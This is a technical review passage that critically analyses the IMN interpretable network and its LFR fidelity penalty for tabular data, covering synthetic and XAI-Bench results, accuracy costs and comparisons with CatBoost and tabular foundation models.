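| Explanation at (2, 4) | Prediction at (2.5, 4), true value 14.5 | Prediction at (2, 4.5), true value 15.5 | LFR penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
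| True coefficients (0; 1, 3) | 14.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything on x₁ (0; 7, 0) | 17.5 | 14 | 5.63 | 7 |
| Everything on x₂ (0; 0, 3.5) | 14 | 15.75 | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| Everything on the intercept (14; 0, 0) | 14 | 14 | 1.25 | 14 |

If the output stays at 14, the L1 penalty is lowest when all the weight is on x₂, while the LFR penalty is lowest at the true coefficients. Their sum is lowest when x₁ has the coefficient 1 − 1.6λ/γ and x₂ has 3 + 0.8λ/γ. This means x₁ disappears from the explanation if γ is 1.6λ or less. If γ is thousands of times larger than λ, the L1 penalty hardly affects the coefficients.

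The LFR penalty requires one more forward pass for each sampled point. It contains no gradient with respect to the input, so it avoids the double backpropagation that SENN's penalty requires. The backbone already supplies the coefficients, so LFR also avoids the regression that the ExpO penalty of Plumb and colleagues requires for every training input.

### Correcting the coefficients and straightening the function

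An IMN's formula is exact at the anchor, so for a step d the gap is

f(x + d) − w₀(x) − w(x)·(x + d) = f(x + d) − f(x) − w(x)·d.

If f is smooth, the change in output is roughly the gradient times the step, plus a term for curvature. This gives

gap ≈ (∇f(x) − w(x))·d + ½dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference ∇f(x) − w(x) is what SENN's penalty measures for tabular data. Better coefficients can reduce that part of the gap. The curvature term doesn't contain the coefficients, and training can generally reduce it only by making the function straighter.

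The step length determines which of the two effects is larger. Suppose there is one feature, its coefficient is wrong by 0.5, and the second derivative is 1. After a step of 0.1, the wrong coefficient contributes 0.05 to the gap and the curvature contributes 0.005. After a step of 1, each contributes 0.5.

The length of the steps depends on the data. With 2,000 rows and two independent, standard normal features, a row near the centre typically has its nearest neighbour about 0.03 away. With 20 such features, the nearest neighbour of a typical row is about 3.6 away. Real tables have correlated features, which bring rows closer together, but the effect of the same penalty can still vary considerably with the number of features. It mostly corrects coefficients when there are few features, but also discourages curvature over long distances when there are many.

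The neighbours may also all lie on one side of the anchor. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the true slope is 2. If the only neighbour is at 1.4 and the penalty samples evenly between the two, the coefficient with the smallest penalty is 2.3. A second neighbour at 0.6 would bring it back to 2. Similarly, the error bound that Eisenberg and colleagues prove for TICL³ grows with the distance between the input and the weighted centre of its neighbours. LFR's neighbour rule makes one-sided neighbourhoods more likely near a decision boundary, where the rows on the other side usually belong to another class.

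That rule also has an advantage, because a classifier has to change its output somewhere between the classes, and the penalty doesn't sample lines that join rows of different classes. On the half-moons data, for example, the network could be nearly straight along short stretches of each moon and still bend in the gap between them. A penalty that adds noise in every direction, such as ExpO's, would discourage some of that bending.

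LFR also allows the coefficients to vary, as long as their changes nearly cancel the intercept's, as they do for the tangent to x₁x₂.

### The synthetic test

Hammer and colleagues first tested LFR on 2,000 training rows with two independent, standard normal features. The targets were 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of layers, and TabResNet, a residual network for tabular data, as backbones. The table gives the coefficients at the one test point they report, (−0.0951, −0.3330).

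| | True value | MLP, plain IMN | MLP, LFR | TabResNet, plain IMN | TabResNet, LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.904 |
| Mean squared test error | 0.0100 (noise alone) | 0.0115 | 0.0118 | 0.0444 | 0.0244 |

With the MLP backbone, a user reading the plain IMN's explanation would conclude that neither feature matters here. The formula gives 0.590, almost the same as its intercept of 0.593, while the true function gives 0.604. The L1 penalty favours putting the output in the intercept when every feature is below 1 in absolute value. The absolute values of the intercept and coefficients sum to 0.607, within 3 per cent of the smallest sum that could produce this output.

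The incentive to collapse was also strong, because collapsing reduces the L1 penalty by about 1.93 at this point. Even at λ = 0.01, the smallest weight Hammer and colleagues tried, this lowers the loss by 0.019, nearly twice the unavoidable error from noise.

With LFR, the MLP recovered the intercept and both effects to within about 0.01, and its test error barely changed. The selected model had γ = 100 and λ = 0.01. At that ratio, the L1 penalty should hardly affect the coefficients unless the steps are extremely short.

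With TabResNet, by contrast, the plain IMN kept 73 per cent of the true effect of x₁ and 78 per cent of that of x₂, so the L1 penalty did not cause a full collapse. LFR corrected the effect of x₂ almost exactly but left the effect of x₁ 15 per cent too small. It also cut the test error by 45 per cent, perhaps because discouraging curvature suits such a smooth target. But without LFR, TabResNet fitted this simple function much worse than the MLP did, which left unusually large room for improvement.

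Hammer and colleagues tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, but not 0. Training a plain IMN without the L1 penalty would have shown whether the collapse comes from that penalty or from the freedom to choose coefficients. If the penalty is the cause, removing it might be a simpler fix than adding another. For the MLP, the selected λ was the lowest value tried and the selected γ was the highest, so a wider search might have favoured a smaller λ or a larger γ.

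The comparison also omits the network's own gradient. The plain MLP's test error was only 0.0015 above the noise, so its output was typically within about 0.04 of the true function. The true function is very smooth, so the network's gradient was probably close to the true effects. In that case, a single backward pass through the plain IMN would have produced a good explanation without LFR. A tiny ripple in the network's output could have made the gradient inaccurate, but calculating the gradient would have shown whether it did.

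The experiment used one seed, and the coefficients come from only one of the 500 test points. Averaging the coefficient errors over all 500 would have taken almost no extra work and would have shown whether the collapse follows the pattern the L1 argument predicts.

Lobet and Chiaromonte would count even the collapsed explanation as "aligned", because the coefficients come before the prediction and produce it. They warn that an aligned explanation is useless if it highlights spurious or random-looking signals. The collapsed IMN has a related fault, since its explanation produces the output but omits everything a user would want to know about the features.

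### Results on XAI-Bench

The XAI-Bench experiments are more informative because they cover four backbones with ten seeds each. Besides TabResNet and the MLP, Hammer and colleagues used FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data) and NODE (which combines differentiable decision trees).

Liu and colleagues use scaled infidelity as their main measure, but they do not report the score of an explanation with every coefficient at zero, which is an important reference value. We can estimate it from the random baseline. Each random coefficient comes from a standard normal distribution and adds 1 to the expected score, so five features add 5. Subtracting 5 from the random scores of 5.98, 6.00 and 8.81 leaves about 1.0, 1.0 and 3.8. For the linear data, the value should be exactly 1 if the features are independent, because the targets are scaled to a variance of 1.

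The table gives scaled infidelity for the plain IMN, then with LFR. The estimates in the second column come from an ordinary TabResNet, so they are only a rough guide for the other networks, whose functions may be steeper or flatter.

| Dataset | All coefficients zero (estimate) | TabResNet | MLP | FT-Transformer | NODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.0 | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
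| Non-linear | 1.0 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 1.15 → 0.37 | 0.70 → 0.28 | 0.84 → 0.55 |
| Piecewise | 3.8 | 3.95 → 0.13 | 4.47 → 3.45 | 19.11 → 3.61 | 3.12 → 2.34 |

The MLP's result on the linear data is probably the clearest evidence that LFR works. The backbone only had to learn constant coefficients, but the plain IMN failed to produce them. Its infidelity was 0.96 ± 0.08, which is what an explanation with no coefficients would score, and its Shapley correlation was only 0.23. With LFR, the infidelity fell to 0.07 and the correlation rose to 0.88, level with the other methods.

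The other three backbones reproduced them almost perfectly without LFR, so collapse is not inevitable, even with an L1 penalty. The choice of backbone seems to matter a lot, since the MLP also collapsed much further than TabResNet in the synthetic test.

On the non-linear data, LFR lowered the average infidelity for every backbone. The 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without LFR overlap for FT-Transformer and NODE, so those two improvements are less certain.

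The piecewise results vary most. LFR cut infidelity by 97 per cent with TabResNet, 81 per cent with FT-Transformer, 25 per cent with NODE and 23 per cent with the MLP. With the MLP, the LFR score of 3.45 ± 0.58 was close to the estimate for zero coefficients and the Shapley correlation was −0.02, so the penalty hardly repaired those explanations. FT-Transformer's average of 3.61 has an interval of ±3.00, so its explanations must have been good with some seeds and poor with others.

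TabResNet's score of 0.13 is surprisingly good for stepwise data, because no linear formula describes a sharp step well. If the perturbations are narrow compared with the distance between steps, even the best coefficients remove only about 35 per cent of the error obtained with zero coefficients. A network with sharp steps and a zero-coefficient score of 3.8 would then score about 2.5 at best. The score of 0.13 therefore suggests that LFR led TabResNet to learn a much smoother function, whose slopes a linear formula can describe.

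Such a formula could be perfectly faithful to the smoother network. But the network would then misrepresent the data, which contain steps, and a user near a threshold would see a gradual effect where there should be a jump. The published XAI-Bench results don't include prediction errors, so they don't show how much this smoothing reduced accuracy.

Smoothing also affects the comparison with LIME. Hammer and colleagues report that LFR beats LIME on the non-linear data (0.09 against 0.43) and the piecewise data (0.13 against 3.20). But LIME was applied to an ordinary TabResNet, while LFR's coefficients explained a network that the penalty had made easier to explain. Running LIME on the LFR network would separate the effect of smoothing from that of the explanation method. LIME's score also depends on its settings. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that LIME's native sampling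 produced more disagreement with the model on held-out points than the alternatives it tested, although the configurations differed in several ways.

SHAP is even less suitable for comparison on this measure, because it outputs contributions instead of rates of change. Using those contributions directly as coefficients would give a score of about 2 on the linear data. SHAP's reported score is 0.09, so Hammer and colleagues presumably divided each contribution by the feature's value, which magnifies any error when the value is near zero. On the non-linear data, SHAP scored 1.61, worse than the score estimated for coefficients of zero.

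The ranking scores improved less consistently. With LFR, the Shapley correlation on the piecewise data rose from 0.34 to 0.81 for TabResNet and from 0.10 to 0.75 for FT-Transformer, but on the non-linear data it stayed near zero for all four backbones. TabResNet's faithfulness score stayed at 0.61 on the non-linear data and fell from 0.76 to 0.72 on the piecewise data.

None of the three datasets contains an interaction between features. Interactions are a major reason for wanting coefficients that change with the input, but only the small synthetic test provides evidence on them. Liu and colleagues also provide a piecewise linear dataset, which would have been a better test. It uses the weights 0, 1, 2 and so on when the features sum to a positive number, and the same weights in reverse order otherwise. The true coefficients are therefore known everywhere and change abruptly at one boundary.

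### Why the plain IMN scores so much worse than before

The original IMN paper, by Kadra and colleagues, reported good Shapley correlations, but Hammer and colleagues report much lower ones on the same three datasets with the same type of backbone.

| Dataset | Paper | Random | LIME | SHAP | IMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Kadra and colleagues | −0.016 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| | Hammer and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
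| Non-linear | Kadra and colleagues | −0.069 | 0.872 | 0.974 | 0.741 |
| | Hammer and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Piecewise | Kadra and colleagues | −0.078 | 0.959 | 0.991 | 0.875 |
| | Hammer and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The IMN's score of −0.03 on the non-linear data is not good evidence that its explanations failed there, because the score couldn't distinguish SHAP from random weights. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, so its correlation with them should be high, but it also fell on this dataset, from 0.974 to 0.09, about the same as random weights.

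Two simple explanations for the discrepancy don't fit the reported numbers. The first is that Hammer and colleagues used strongly correlated features. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the score of random coefficients on the linear data to about 5.5, but the reported score is 5.98 ± 0.20, which matches independent features. The second is that they simply scored coefficients where Kadra and colleagues scored contributions. On the linear data, that would give an average correlation of about zero, because each feature is negative as often as it is positive, but they report 0.88.

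The two papers probably calculate the scores differently. Faithfulness in XAI-Bench is a correlation, and random weights should score about zero, as they did for Kadra and colleagues. In the later paper, they score between 0.56 and 0.65. Some of its ROAR-faithfulness scores are above 1, the maximum for a correlation, and the highest is 1.56. Comparisons between the papers are therefore not valid, though those within each paper may still be.

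A different calculation probably doesn't explain all of the fall in correlation on the piecewise data, which was 0.14 for LIME, 0.32 for SHAP and 0.53 for the IMN. Differences in training may explain some of the IMN's larger fall. Kadra and colleagues used snapshot ensembling, which combines versions of a network saved at different stages of one training run and could average out some of the variation in the coefficients. They also used a default L1 weight of 0.1, whereas Hammer and colleagues tuned theirs for prediction. Identifying the cause would require an experiment that changes one of these choices at a time.

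### Does the method guarantee faithful explanations?

Hammer and colleagues write that their constraint "guarantees faithful explanations". Four months earlier, Thambawita and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the LFR paper, had described the plain IMN's weights as "yielding faithful local explanations". The LFR paper now calls those weights "inherently unreliable". The correction is welcome, but the new claim is also too strong.

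LFR's penalty is an average over training rows, added to a loss with other terms, so training can leave a large gap at some rows if this improves the predictions. The penalty also doesn't cover new inputs. Wicker and colleagues' certified limit on changes in the gradient is closer to a guarantee, and LFR provides no comparable limit. The poor piecewise results with the MLP are a direct counterexample to the claim.

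The main measure also resembles the training penalty. Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test by the comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one, and how it combines the results. LFR and infidelity both square the gap between predicted and actual outputs and then average, so they differ mainly in which nearby points they compare. An improvement in scaled infidelity is therefore unsurprising, and it isn't independent confirmation that LFR improves faithfulness. The improvement is still useful, because users need coefficients to predict the effect of a change, and the measure could have revealed a failure on points that LFR doesn't sample.

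#### Directions without neighbours

The choice of points is a more serious weakness, because a neighbour only tests the coefficients in the direction in which it lies. In regression, the rule that neighbours must have similar targets works against the purpose of the penalty. Take the target x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 4) again, with a neighbour at (5, 3). The target is 14 at both points and everywhere on the line between them. Any multiple of the true coefficients (1, 3) predicts this correctly with a suitable intercept, including zero coefficients with an intercept of 14. If all the neighbours had exactly the same target, the penalty would leave the overall size of the coefficients undetermined. In practice the targets differ slightly, and the synthetic test shows that these differences can be enough to recover the right size.

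In classification, the penalty does not test the coefficients in directions towards other classes. Suppose most refused applicants have debts of 50 to 60 per cent of income and most approved ones have debts of 10 to 20 per cent. Two refused neighbours then differ little in debt, so the penalty barely constrains the debt coefficient. It also allows the network to be nonlinear anywhere between 20 and 50 per cent. A refused applicant wants to know what would lead to approval, but LFR does not check the coefficients along the line from that applicant to an approved one.

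This problem is worse for wide tables. An anchor's five neighbours provide at most five directions, however many points the penalty samples on each line. With 20 features, the anchor's coefficients can change in at least 15 independent ways without affecting its penalty. The backbone shares its parameters across all rows, so constraints from other anchors will reduce this freedom, but it is unclear by how much.

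When features are redundant, even many neighbours may not determine the coefficients. The census data has two versions of education, and any two people who differ in one also differ in the other. The network could give the whole effect of education to either version, or a large positive effect to one and a large negative effect to the other, and still predict every real neighbour correctly.

Different sets of coefficients can also have low error when the function is curved. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found that changing how LIME samples its points altered the coefficients and the feature rankings without a comparable change in accuracy on held-out points. It concludes that neither set of coefficients is automatically wrong, because each can describe a different aspect of the model. LFR's coefficients should similarly depend on which neighbours it uses, so comparing explanations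 under different neighbour rules would be a useful check.

#### The missing comparisons

The experiments compare LFR with the plain IMN, LIME and SHAP, but not with the two closest alternatives, one of which is the gradient of the plain IMN. If this gradient predicted nearby outputs as well as LFR's coefficients do, users could keep the plain IMN and ignore its generated coefficients.

The other is an ordinary network trained with ExpO and explained by LIME. Comparing the two methods at equal prediction error would show how much LFR gains from built-in coefficients and how much from a more locally linear function. LFR should have an advantage at the input itself, where its formula is exact.

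No independent group seems to have repeated the experiments. Eisenberg and colleagues published a related method in October 2026, but their table of comparable designs includes neither the IMN nor LFR.

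## How much predictive accuracy does faithfulness cost?

A network that outputs coefficients for each input can still represent any function, so this design need not reduce accuracy. Requiring those coefficients to predict the output at neighbouring inputs does limit how sharply the function can bend. The IMN's accuracy study gives a fairly good measure of how outputting coefficients affects accuracy, but the evidence on the effect of the added requirement is much weaker. Hammer and colleagues tested LFR's accuracy on seven real datasets, but logistic regression did about as well as the deep networks on them, so there was little accuracy to lose.

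### Why perfect local linearity makes a model linear

Suppose one linear formula gives a network's exact output throughout a neighbourhood A, and another does so throughout a neighbourhood B. Both formulas must give the same outputs where A and B overlap. A linear formula in p features has p + 1 coefficients, counting the intercept, and its values at p + 1 points determine all of them unless the points are badly placed (for example, three points on one line when there are two features). The two formulas are therefore identical if the overlap contains enough well-placed points. If a chain of neighbourhoods that overlap in this way covers the data, all their formulas are identical by the same argument, and the network is a single linear regression across the data.

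The function |x| consists of two straight pieces, but no single line fits it exactly over a neighbourhood that extends to both sides of zero. Likewise, a ReLU network can keep its separate linear pieces and have zero linear error only if no neighbourhood crosses a boundary between them.

The argument fails if the data form separate clusters, since each cluster can then have its own formula. It also fails if the overlaps are too thin. LFR checks only the lines from each row to a few neighbours, so in a table with many columns, two nearby rows can have different formulas without incurring a penalty. This protects accuracy but also means LFR can miss errors in the coefficients.

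Training usually allows some linear error, and the loss of predictive accuracy then depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. For f(x) = cx²/2, the tangent's root-mean-square error over normally distributed steps of standard deviation s is about 0.87cs². If this error can be at most 0.01, then with s = 0.1, c can be as large as 1.15, and the curve can sag 2.3 below the straight line joining its points at x = −2 and x = 2. With s = 1, it can sag by only 0.023. A network penalised over short distances can therefore still learn most smooth patterns, but with the same tolerance over long distances it becomes almost a linear regression.

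### Why a mild penalty can improve predictions

A flexible network can fit some of the noise in its training labels, which adds bends that don't exist in the true function. A penalty on linear error discourages those bends along with the real ones.

The witness method described earlier gives a simple way to calculate the balance, because it moves a flexible network's output from the label y towards a local linear model's prediction g, giving (y + λg)/(1 + λ). Suppose the label's noise has variance σ², and curvature makes g wrong by b. If g averages over enough inputs to have almost no noise of its own, the output's expected squared error, measured against the true function, is

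(σ² + λ²b²)/(1 + λ)².

The table uses σ² = 1.

| Error of the local linear model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 (nearly straight function) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| b = 2 (strongly curved function) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.60 | 4.00 |

The best penalty weight is λ = σ²/b². A small enough penalty helps in both rows, even though the linear model in the second row is less accurate than the noisy label. A heavy penalty greatly reduces accuracy on the curved function but does almost no harm on the straighter one.

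Real networks have less to gain than this, because early stopping, weight decay and similar methods already prevent them from fitting all the noise. But the pattern matches several experiments. Prediction error fell on three of ExpO's seven regression datasets, and SENN's accuracy on COMPAS sometimes rose with its gradient penalty. On LFR's real datasets, Hammer and colleagues found that AUROC generally rose as γ increased, then fell when the penalty became too strong.

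An improvement in accuracy from a mild fidelity penalty may only mean that the original network needed more regularisation. It doesn't show that faithfulness can be increased without losing accuracy.

### What the IMN's form costs

Kadra and colleagues tested the plain IMN, which has no fidelity penalty, on the 35 classification datasets of the AutoML benchmark. The datasets range from 690 to 539,383 rows, and some have thousands of features. The team tuned every method for up to 100 trials or one day and compared the methods by average AUROC rank.

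The IMN ranked significantly higher than logistic regression and decision trees, but did not differ significantly from CatBoost or from TabResNet, the ordinary network on which its backbone is based. TabResNet is the more useful comparison because it has nearly the same architecture and capacity as the IMN, and differs mainly in not generating coefficients. The median training time was 192 seconds for the IMN and 252 for TabResNet.

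A non-significant result here is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. Kadra and colleagues used Nemenyi's test, which, with five methods and 35 datasets, can detect a difference only if two average ranks are more than about one place apart. They also list the AUROC with default settings, averaged over ten runs, for each of 36 datasets, so we can count how often one method beats another.

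| Compared with | IMN higher | IMN lower | Equal to three decimals | IMN's average difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 28 | 5 | 3 | +0.029 |
| TabResNet | 8 | 20 | 8 | −0.003 |
| CatBoost (one dataset missing) | 7 | 24 | 4 | −0.010 |

The IMN lost to TabResNet more than twice as often as it won. If wins and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. So the IMN probably predicts slightly worse, but a difference of 0.003 is negligible for most purposes.

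Two of the largest drops in AUROC were on datasets with thousands of features. AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.841 on guillermo (about 4,300 features) and from 0.838 to 0.817 on robert (about 7,200 features and ten classes). On robert, the backbone has to generate about 72,000 coefficients for every row, which may make it harder to train. The L1 penalty on those coefficients could also contribute to the drop.

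These results concern only accuracy. They show that a network can generate its own coefficients and lose little accuracy, even when those coefficients describe its behaviour badly.

### LFR on seven datasets

Hammer and colleagues tested LFR on seven classification datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They left out the largest ones because tuning every method on them would have taken too much computation. The table shows AUROC.

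| Dataset | Rows, features | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabResNet | Plain IMN | IMN with LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-g | 1,000, 20 | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.784 |
| KC1 (software defects) | 2,109, 21 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.749 | 0.783 |
| Blood transfusion | 748, 4 | 0.734 | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.717 |
| Australian (credit cards) | 690, 14 | 0.915 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
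| Christine | 414 (as listed), 1,636 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Jasmine | 2,984, 144 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.828 | 0.816 | 0.855 |
| Fabert | 8,237, 800 | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Average | | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.808 | 0.818 |

LFR raised AUROC on five datasets and lowered it on two, with an average gain of about 0.01. Hammer and colleagues conclude that LFR improves predictive performance and does not sacrifice accuracy for explainability.

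Seven datasets are too few to establish that. If LFR made no difference on average, it would still have about a 23 per cent chance of winning on at least five of the seven. If the seven differences are treated as a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average gain runs from about −0.013 to +0.035.

The table has no error bars, and the individual scores are probably noisy. If the researchers held out a fifth of the blood transfusion data for testing, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.7 would be about 0.05, twice the reported gain. Comparing two models on the same rows removes some of this noise. On credit-g, the tuned IMN scored 0.863 in the study by Kadra and colleagues and 0.794 in this table, while logistic regression scored 0.852 in that study and 0.784 in this table. Since both methods shifted by about 0.07, the choice of test rows probably explains much of the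 difference between the studies.

The choice of datasets is a bigger problem. Logistic regression, which is linear everywhere, averaged 0.820, slightly above LFR and only 0.009 below CatBoost. In the earlier default-setting scores, the plain IMN's average lead over logistic regression was less than 0.001 on these seven datasets, compared with 0.036 on the other 29. If a linear model predicts about as well as a deep network, making the network more linear can hardly reduce its accuracy and may well improve it.

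A better test would use datasets on which logistic regression fails. The AutoML benchmark has several.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | TabResNet | Plain IMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | 0.805 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 0.683 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Jungle chess (board positions) | 0.797 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

Phoneme has only 5,404 rows and five features, so including it would have taken little compute. If LFR kept the AUROC near 0.95 on it while making the coefficients accurate, that would be much stronger evidence than a small gain on credit-g.

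Hammer and colleagues probably list the wrong size for the Christine dataset. They give 414 rows, while Kadra and colleagues give 5,418, and the two papers agree on the row counts of the other six datasets. CatBoost also scored almost the same on Christine in both papers (0.818 and 0.819), which would be surprising if one of them had used only 414 rows with 1,636 features.

The second is TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Its AUROC was 0.527 on credit-g, 0.496 on blood transfusion and 0.434 on Australian, while random guessing would score 0.5. Kadra and colleagues got similar scores from TabNet with default settings (0.511, 0.516 and 0.463), but tuning raised credit-g to 0.741 and blood transfusion to 0.668. Hammer and colleagues gave each model 50 tuning trials, so either the tuning failed or something else went wrong. Beating these scores is therefore not evidence that a model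 is competitive.

### How the tuning score treats accuracy

Hammer and colleagues propose choosing LFR's weight γ by maximising

S = αD + (1 − α)R.

D is a measure of predictive performance between 0 and 1, such as AUROC. R compares the LFR penalty on validation data after training with weight γ, written I(γ), with its value for the plain IMN:

R = I(0)/(I(γ) + I(0)).

R is 0.5 for the plain IMN and 1 for coefficients with no error. Hammer and colleagues set α to 0.5 and report that the selected models had R between 0.98 and 0.99, so the coefficient error was roughly 50 to 100 times smaller than in the plain IMN. They also report that models with higher R generally had higher AUROC, so they found no conflict between faithfulness and predictive accuracy.

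With equal weights, the score would tolerate a very large conflict. A model with R = 0.98 beats the plain IMN unless its AUROC is lower by more than

0.48 × (1 − α)/α.

At α = 0.5 this limit is 0.48, so a model with an AUROC of 0.50 would be preferred to a plain IMN with 0.95. At α = 0.9 the limit is 0.053, and at α = 0.99 it is 0.005. Someone who would give up no more than half a percentage point of AUROC for a faithful explanation therefore needs an α of about 0.99.

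Once the error is small, however, reducing it further has little effect on the score. Cutting the error from a hundredth of its original size to a thousandth raises R by only 0.009, and at α = 0.5 an equally small loss of AUROC cancels this out. Among models with good fidelity, the score therefore mostly selects for accuracy, which is probably why the selected models were usually close to the highest AUROC. The score is a sensible way to choose among such models, but only the AUROC scores themselves can support the finding of no trade-off.

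AUROC also can't detect the loss of calibration when all the logits shrink in proportion, because it depends only on how a model ranks the rows. The logits may have partly shrunk this way in ExpO's hospital experiment. Halving every logit would raise R from 0.5 to 0.8. A model could therefore gain 0.15 on S at α = 0.5 even though its explanation was no better relative to the size of its output and its probabilities were less confident than they should be. The prediction loss used in training discourages such shrinkage, but a heavy penalty could outweigh it. Reporting the log loss, which penalises badly calibrated probabilities, would reveal the problem.

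Hammer and colleagues describe the tuning on the seven OpenML datasets as maximising validation AUROC, so it is unclear how much S mattered there. On Christine and Fabert, tuning selected γ = 20, although a smaller value such as 0.5 did noticeably better on the test set. They attribute this to high variance in tables with many features and suggest averaging over several seeds. Part of the drop in predictive performance on Christine may therefore come from a poor choice of γ, rather than from faithfulness reducing performance at every γ.

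### Is there a general trade-off?

Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the view that interpretable models must be less accurate. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data have a clear structure and meaningful features. Crook, Schlüter and Speith also question this view in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023).

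Much of the evidence concerns generalised additive models (GAMs), which replace each straight line in a regression with a curve:

f(x) = β₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + sₚ(xₚ).

A user can plot each curve in a generalised additive model (GAM) and see its feature's effect on every prediction. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 model runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be accurate, but GAMs may still be less accurate on particular datasets.

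Interactions between features are the most likely reason that faithfulness would reduce accuracy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions but remain competitive on small tables. In the extreme case where the target is x₁x₂ and the two features are independent and standard normal, the best GAM predicts zero everywhere and explains none of the variance. An IMN can represent this function exactly, as can a GAM with an added term for the pair. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to choose which pairs to add.

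Kadra and colleagues' results are poor evidence for their further claim that neural additive models (NAMs) sacrifice performance for interpretability. NAMs are GAMs with a small network for each curve. With default settings, the NAM scored below logistic regression on 20 of the 21 datasets where it ran. A NAM can represent any logistic regression by making its curves straight, so additivity can't explain the lower scores. Poor training or unsuitable settings seem more likely causes.

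The type of task may also matter. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 binary classification datasets. The methods ranked clearly in regression, with explainable boosting machines (a kind of GAM) and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula) at the top and linear models near the bottom. In classification, the scores of most methods overlapped heavily. The study compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't measure how far their accuracy is from that of black boxes. But it suggests that forcing a model to be nearly linear loses more accuracy in regression, and the seven real datasets used to test LFR are all classification tasks.

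Both sides can therefore be right about different data. A general trade-off seems unlikely, because many tabular datasets contain little non-linearity that a model can learn. But where accuracy depends on sharp thresholds or strong curvature within the neighbourhood, the limit on how much the model's function can bend is mathematical, so better training can't remove it.

### A stronger black box than CatBoost

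The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model also depends on the best alternative, which has changed. The IMN and LFR papers both use CatBoost as their strongest comparison, but tabular foundation models now usually outperform it. These are large networks, mostly pretrained on synthetic tables, that take a new table's training rows as input and predict the missing labels without further training. The best-known family is TabPFN.

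*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUROC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about whether borrowers default. TabPFN-3 also explained more of the variance on 6 of 7 datasets about how much lenders lose after a default.

Its successor came out in September. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the new model ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and every method in the top ten is either a foundation model or a system that automatically tunes and combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 leads one of the strongest such systems by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 68 per cent of pairwise comparisons. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) present a model that beats TabPFN-3 overall on TabArena but ranks only 11th of 99 methods.

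Older methods still outperform tabular foundation models on some data. In mindfulmodeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, current foundation models perform best on about 83 per cent of 189 classification tasks, and decision-tree methods or tuned neural networks perform best on the rest. Prior Labs found that tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks outperformed TabPFN-3.5 on very large tables and on tables where the test rows come from new groups or later dates. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) reports that foundation models performed best as a family on 94 biomedical datasets, but that tree-based models and tuned multilayer perceptrons remained highly competitive.

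Neither the IMN nor the LFR experiments include a foundation model. LFR's average AUROC was 0.011 below CatBoost's on its seven datasets, so it probably trails the best current models by somewhat more. That gap combines the accuracy lost to faithful coefficients with the accuracy gained from pretraining, and only the loss is due to interpretability. A model can have both interpretability and pretraining, since TICL³ already combines linear formulas with a pretrained model.
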